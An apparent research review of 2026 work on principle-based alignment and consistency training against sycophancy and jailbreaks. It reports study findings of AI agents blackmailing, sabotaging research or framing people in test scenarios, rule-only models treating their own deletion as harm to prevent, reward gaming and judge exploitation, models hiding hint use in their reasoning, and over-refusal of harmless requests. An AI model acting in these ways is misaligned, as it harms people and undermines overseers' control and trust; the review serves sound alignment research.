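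### Reasoning about unfamiliar principles

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to apply whatever principles are in its prompt, instead of teaching it a fixed policy. The model drafts a reply, checks the draft against the principles, decides whether to keep or revise it, and writes a final version.

In training, the model first learns this format from examples written largely by GPT-4.1, each with 8 to 15 principles drawn from a pool of 125. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model when a judge model prefers its revision over its draft. The judge also compares the draft with the untrained model's reply, because otherwise the model could earn rewards by writing bad drafts and fixing them.

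Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 new principles and on two fields the training hadn't covered, finance and medicine. The table compares each trained model with its untrained version, which was prompted to critique and revise its replies. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that the trained model won, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

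| Model | New principles | New principles, both revised | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 67% | 55% | 68% | 76% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 85% | 59% | 72% | 86% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82% | 65% | 57% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 77% | 59% | 60% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87% | 83% | 80% | 86% |

The second column includes only cases where both versions revised their drafts. In those cases, the two Olmo models' leads were small enough to be due to chance, so much of their overall advantage may come from revising more often. For Mistral and Tulu, the revisions themselves were clearly better.

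Bell and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 7B with the older constitutional method. The Reflect-Reasoning version won 77% of comparisons against this model on the new principles, even when the constitutionally trained model had those principles in its prompt. In finance, it won only 59%.

Refusals became more informative but hardly less frequent. Across all tests, the trained models refused 3,179 times, while untrained models given the principles in their prompts refused 3,224 times. The share of refusals that offered neither an explanation nor an alternative was 18% for the untrained models and 8% for the trained ones. An explanation can help a user guess how the model will respond to a similar request, if the stated reason actually determined the refusal. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the models' final replies always follow from their reasoning.

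They also hired 162 people to check the judge's choices. Individual raters agreed with the majority of the others only 52% to 73% of the time, depending on the test. People evidently interpret the same principles differently, so a model could plausibly reach either verdict in many cases. If its interpretation changes from one chain of thought to the next, its replies will change too.

### Reasons compared with examples

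Anthropic has compared training on good behaviour alone with training on good behaviour and the reasons for it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on several datasets:

| Further training | Size of dataset | Misaligned behaviour |
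|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30M tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30M tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3M tokens | about 1% |

The researchers added instructions to the system prompt to generate replies with ethical reasoning, then removed those instructions before training. The reasoning appeared in the reply itself because they had turned off the model's separate thinking.

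The advice dataset is the most striking case because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model trained on it matched the best result from similar scenarios with about 1/28 as much data, and also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Good behaviour carried over from conversations to an agent's own actions.

This doesn't isolate the effect of reasons as cleanly as Kim and Kim's experiment. One set of added instructions also told the model to be deeply opposed to deception and to defer to humans, so the replies probably differed in other ways. In the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better, and omitting that step raised misaligned behaviour to 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the explanation.

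Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In others, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

In a toy experiment, Anthropic researchers trained each model on documents explaining one of two values, then fine-tuned all the models on the same preferences about cheese. On new subjects such as literature and transport, each model's preferences tended to follow the value in its own documents. This suggests that explanations matter because the same examples can fit more than one rule, and an explanation can influence which one a model learns. In refusal training, an explanation could help a model learn to refuse requests for help with theft, rather than requests containing the words "break into".

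### Broad principles and specific rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards principles that require judgement. Anthropic says in its January 2026 constitution that it hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rule the company might write. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the company's description of intended behaviour around five values and calls for good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

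Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had argued that specific guidance replaces many separate judgements and "reduces variation across similar prompts", but OpenAI gave no measurement of this reduction. The company also noted that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI thinks deliberative alignment helps with this problem but doesn't solve it completely.

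Broad principles can leave a model a lot of room for judgement, as the revised Spec shows. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the model should neither follow instructions only literally nor privately decide what a user "really" wants. If someone asks for help sending an angry email, the model may point out "when appropriate" that they might regret it. The model could easily give this warning for one wording of the request and not for another, without clearly breaking the rule in either case.

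Examples can narrow that room if they cover difficult cases. OpenAI said in March that the Spec's examples often come from near an important decision boundary. But Mowshowitz objects that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so don't show what to do when the values conflict. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and is testing new ways to teach the values.

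Developers can combine reasons with specific guidance. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found explaining the values behind rules worked better than listing rules alone, and that concrete guidance worked better than telling a model to behave like an ethical human. Models that had only rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. The researchers hadn't yet tested whether the benefits survive reinforcement learning.

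### New subjects and new wordings

Doing well on new subjects doesn't guarantee consistency across paraphrases. Suppose a model handles half of all medical requests properly, and its verdict never depends on the wording. Training could raise that share to 80% but leave the remaining failures scattered randomly across wordings. The model would then follow its principles more often but be less consistent across paraphrases.

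No controlled study appears to have measured whether teaching a model principles or reasons makes its verdicts more consistent across ordinary paraphrases. Researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same requests, using bare refusals for some copies and reasons or policy reasoning for others. They would then need to send each copy several wordings of each new request, and repeat every wording to measure random variation.

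Kutasov and colleagues report a result that comes close to a test of how wording affects behaviour. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so this model's good behaviour depended partly on a surface feature. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model relied on what it had learned about AIs from ordinary text, much of it science fiction.

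That model predates the newer training, but the other result doesn't. After training on constitution documents, models still answered differently when researchers asked "what does Claude think" instead of "what do you think". The gap persisted when the training included good examples of answers in line with the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. The two questions would mean the same thing to a model that fully identified with Claude, so the researchers take the gap as a sign that the model still doesn't fully identify with the character whose principles it has learned.

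## Training a model to answer alike with and without irrelevant text

A model given written principles has to work out which features of a prompt should affect its reply. In consistency training, developers instead pick some text that shouldn't matter, such as the user's guess at the answer, and train the model to reply as it would without that text.

Much of this work targets sycophancy, a failure of local consistency. A model should give the same answer to "What is 2 + 2?" whether or not the user adds "I think it's 5." Pres and colleagues define a violation as two prompts that ask for the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and get replies with different meanings.

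### Sycophancy before and after later training

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested the common claim that preference tuning causes sycophancy. They used 741 saved versions of models from 30 open training runs, from early text prediction to release. They showed each version a short moral story and a first verdict, which they had written but presented as the model's own. A user then either disagreed or, as a baseline, made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Partway through its text-prediction training, OLMo 3 7B dropped the first verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark, and disagreement raised that rate by 24 percentage points.

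In most of the runs, models already gave way to users after the text-prediction stage, before any later training. OLMo's figure for giving way rose from 24 points to 59 soon after its developers added instruction-like data to that stage. Later training raised the figure in some models and lowered it in others, with a median change of 11 points.

Later training had a clearer effect on which stories a model gave in to pressure on. The base model's pattern usually predicted little of the released model's, while the pattern of the version saved after DPO predicted most of it. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the DPO version removed 85% of the error left after accounting for behaviour without pressure, compared with 19% for a model trained differently from the same base. Two assistants built on the same base model can therefore be equally sycophantic on average but give in on different questions,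 so experience with one does little to predict where the other will give in.

### Using the plain-prompt reply as the target

*Consistency training* covers several methods. The one that most later work builds on comes from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), where training on one kind of misleading hint also reduced the effect of eight others. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to larger models and to refusals. It has three steps:

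1. Take a plain prompt *x* and make an altered prompt *x′* by adding text that shouldn't change the reply.
2. Have the current model reply to the plain prompt, and save its reply *y*.
3. Fine-tune the model to give that same reply to the altered prompt.

The loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x',y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x),$$

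where π<sub>0</sub> is the model before this training. "BCT" stands for bias-augmented consistency training.

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal state instead of its output. The plain and altered prompts end with the same tokens. ACT records the original model's activations *h*<sub>0</sub> at those tokens as it reads the plain prompt, then trains the model to reproduce them when it reads the altered one:

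$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x')-h_{0,t,l}(x)\right\|^2\right].$$

Here *t* runs over the shared final tokens and *l* over the layers. The recorded activations stay fixed, so the loss directly trains only the model's activations on the altered prompt. ACT does not require a reply.

### Results up to Gemini 2.5 Flash

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues used multiple-choice exam questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided that answer. The last column is a rough ceiling, since even a model that ignored the user would sometimes pick the suggested answer by mistake. The ceiling assumes that these mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options.

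| Model | Original | BCT | ACT | If the suggestion had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 97% |

In the Gemma models, training closed between a third and just over half of the gap to the ceiling. In Gemini, BCT closed about 30% of it and ACT hardly any. Accuracy on the unaltered questions changed by at most 2.5 points.

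For refusals, the altered prompts surrounded a harmful request with misleading text. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, including a version of DPO that preferred the reply to the plain prompt over the reply to the altered one:

| Test | Original | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 3.5% |
| Harmful requests answered (WildGuardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
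| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% | 83.7% |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% | 63.8% |

BCT made Gemini refuse harmful requests far more consistently, but it also made it refuse a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which are written in the style of disguised harmful ones. The training data may explain this, because Irpan and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that the model refused in plain form and answered in altered form, so every target was a refusal. Ignoring the added text and refusing whenever similar text appears both fit this data equally well, and Gemini seems to have partly learned the second rule. They left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and expect that adding them would reduce the false refusals. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut harmful answers on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%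 without changing the XSTest result.

### Why the targets come from the model itself

Developers could instead reuse replies written by people or by an older model. Irpan and colleagues point out that such replies go stale in two ways. If the company changes its policy on refusals, the old replies train the model to follow the old policy. If a weaker model wrote them, training on them may make the new model's answers worse. Replies from the current model avoid both problems because they reflect its present policy and abilities.

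The evidence that training on an older model's replies does harm is mixed. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its exam accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. But GPT-3.5 Turbo comes from another developer and writes differently, so the age of the replies may not be the only cause. To train refusals, they used replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is only one generation older. That model answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, more than the model trained on fresh replies, though it also answered 11.2% of the harmful ClearHarm requests.

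### Training on replies to the altered prompt

BCT trains a model on a fixed set of replies, which it may partly memorise. In Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the model in training writes its own reply *y* to the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the plain prompt and scores every token of that reply. The training signal for each token is

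$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x',y_{<t})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The sum of this over a reply, averaged over many replies, is the KL divergence between the new model's replies to the altered prompt and the original model's replies to the plain one.

Across three models, this method cut the rate of choosing a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for training on fixed replies. Each model trained this way gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion on at least 88% of questions.

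On-policy and fixed-reply training for refusals did about equally well on a fixed set of altered requests. Han and colleagues also trained a program to find wordings that defeated each model, and the on-policy models resisted about 99% of its attempts. It is unclear how much better this is than fixed-reply training, because the paper's abstract reports 87% for the fixed-reply models but its results report about 95%. Fixed-reply training for refusals cut gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks to below 10%, while on-policy training preserved much more of its ability. Those fixed-reply runs used a learning rate ten times that of the on-policy runs, which could account for some of the damage.

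The same procedure works when the extra text is useful. In another experiment, the frozen copy's prompt included a relevant safety fact, such as that children under two shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the prompt for the model in training contained only a request for a recipe. The model learned to give the warning without the fact in its prompt.

### Matching the answer but not the reasoning

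A reply to a plain prompt never mentions the user's opinion, so BCT also trains the model not to mention it. If the opinion still affects some answers, anyone reading the model's reasoning loses a useful warning. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that, among answers that had switched to the hinted option, models mentioned the hint substantially less often after BCT.

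Their alternative matches only the rate of a chosen behaviour. Suppose a model picks option B in 40% of its replies when the user suggests B, and in 5% when the user suggests nothing. With *T* equal to 1 for replies that pick B and 0 for the rest, each reply to the altered prompt earns the reward

$$-(p_{\text{altered}}-p_{\text{plain}})(T-p_{\text{altered}}).$$

Replies that pick B get a reward of −0.21 and the others get +0.14, so reinforcement learning makes B less common. As the two rates converge, the rewards shrink to zero. The rewards don't depend directly on whether the model mentions the hint.

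Imran and colleagues trained on one kind of hint and tested on five others. Rate matching reduced the average effect of those five in both Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, while BCT did so only in Llama. The models mostly kept mentioning hints, although gpt-oss mentioned the kind it was trained on less often. Rate matching worked with 64 training questions, whereas BCT needed about 2,000, but rate matching required 256 sampled replies per question.

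### Other internal targets and other failures

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more internal targets. The first is attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Training penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) between the weights for the plain and altered prompts. The second is the activations inside the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Here training penalises the angle between the activations for the two prompts.

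They also applied consistency training to four further failures:

- adopting a harmful character's views after reading facts about that person
- continuing a harmful reply that somebody else began
- writing as if distressed after a user repeatedly rejects its answers
- returning to bad behaviour when a phrase from earlier training reappears

BCT greatly reduced all four. After BCT, the models never continued a harmful beginning in the test set, which suggests that it can train the kind of recovery that shallow alignment lacks. The internal methods made the apparent distress worse. They match how the model processes a prompt, but this problem develops over many of the model's own replies.

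Gautam and colleagues then used Gemma 3 27B to test whether training against one failure helps with other failures. They report sycophancy relative to the untrained model and distress on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Training | Sycophancy | Harmful requests answered | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Against sycophancy (MLP target) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Against misleading text around harmful requests (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
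| Against distress (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

In the third row, oddly, training on harmful requests more than halved sycophancy but didn't improve refusals. The last row shows a more serious risk, that making a model more consistent in one respect can make it less safe in another. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

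### Which answer should move

Most of these methods treat the plain prompt as the reliable one and change only the response to the altered prompt. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, explain why treating both prompts alike is risky. They use several versions of the same request. A program can check the model's replies to some versions, such as multiple-choice questions, but a less reliable AI judge has to score the open-ended ones.

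Let *R*<sub>1</sub> be the error rate on a checkable version and *R*<sub>2</sub> the error rate on an open-ended one. A symmetric method adds a penalty for the variance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{(R_1-R_2)^2}{4}.$$

The slope of this loss with respect to *R*<sub>1</sub> is ½[1 − λ(*R*<sub>2</sub> − *R*<sub>1</sub>)]. If *R*<sub>1</sub> is 10% and *R*<sub>2</sub> is 50%, the slope is negative whenever λ is above 2.5, so the model can lower its loss by getting more of the checkable questions wrong. With a smaller λ, the penalty still weakens the incentive to improve on them.

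Wang and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the squared difference between *R*<sub>2</sub> and *R*<sub>1</sub> while treating *R*<sub>1</sub> as a constant. The penalty then pushes only on the open-ended version. They trained Qwen2.5 14B by reinforcement learning and counted how often it handled every version of a request correctly. These are the results on unfamiliar sets of prompts:

| Training | Safety | Moral choices | Maths |
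|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 14% | 15% | 41% |
| With the symmetric penalty | 9% | 4% | 42% |
| With the anchored penalty | 61% | 48% | 61% |

The symmetric penalty did little harm in maths, where most versions are checkable. Some of the anchored method's gain comes from better answers in general, since accuracy on single safety prompts also rose, from 73% to 88%. The method can still make a good answer worse, because when the model scores better on the open-ended version, the penalty pushes that score towards its score on the checkable one. Wang and colleagues treat such high scores as a sign that the model has exploited the judge, but some of the replies may really be better.

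### When the plain answer is already bad

Training a model to match its answer to the plain prompt helps only if that answer is good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it is bad. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each fault appeared after consistency training.

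| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in a task | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. BCT did so in 13 of 20, which could easily be chance.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference between this result and Irpan and colleagues' to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered plain prompts honestly, whereas Africa and Mani's were already systematically sycophantic. The plain prompts given to the sycophantic models were maths problems with no user's answer to agree with, but the models may still have used the fixed template of validation and praise that their sycophantic replies tended to follow. Across Africa and Mani's wider set of consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models that had been made sycophantic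 and fell by 0.2 points in instruction-tuned ones.

They argue that consistency training strengthens faults that are stable across prompts and suppresses erratic ones. Their evidence is that small and large Llama models differed about ten times as much in their loophole-seeking replies as in their sycophantic ones. Because this compares two models, it is only indirect evidence of how one model varies across nearby prompts.

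In a separate test of harmful requests, the average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so the consistency objective isn't necessarily responsible.

### Deciding which text is irrelevant

A user's opinion is sometimes good evidence. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives option A a 50% chance of being right and option B 30%, and the user picks B. If this user is right 60% of the time and their mistakes fall evenly on the other three options, B's chance rises to 66%, so the model should change its answer. Consistency training would teach it to stay with A, because the developer who writes the training pairs has decided to treat the user's opinion as irrelevant.

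Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether this training also makes models follow correct hints less. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching, all on the same questions. Then they took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and added a hint towards either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and correct hints had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Changing BCT's targets to reflect whether the hint was right mostly weakened the effect on both kinds of hint.

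A model can also look consistent simply because it favours one answer letter, whatever the question. After rate matching, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that had no hint. A model that favours D will keep answering D when a hint points to another letter.

In Gupta and colleagues' main experiments, every training hint came before the question, and the benefit depended heavily on that position. When they compared hints that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the effect of wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% of the effect of those placed after the options. Rate matching in Llama depended least on position. All the methods also worked less well on new kinds of hint, and BCT barely reduced their effect in Llama. Training BCT with hints in four positions extended its benefit to hints at the end of the prompt in both models, but in Llama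 it halved the benefit for hints at the start.
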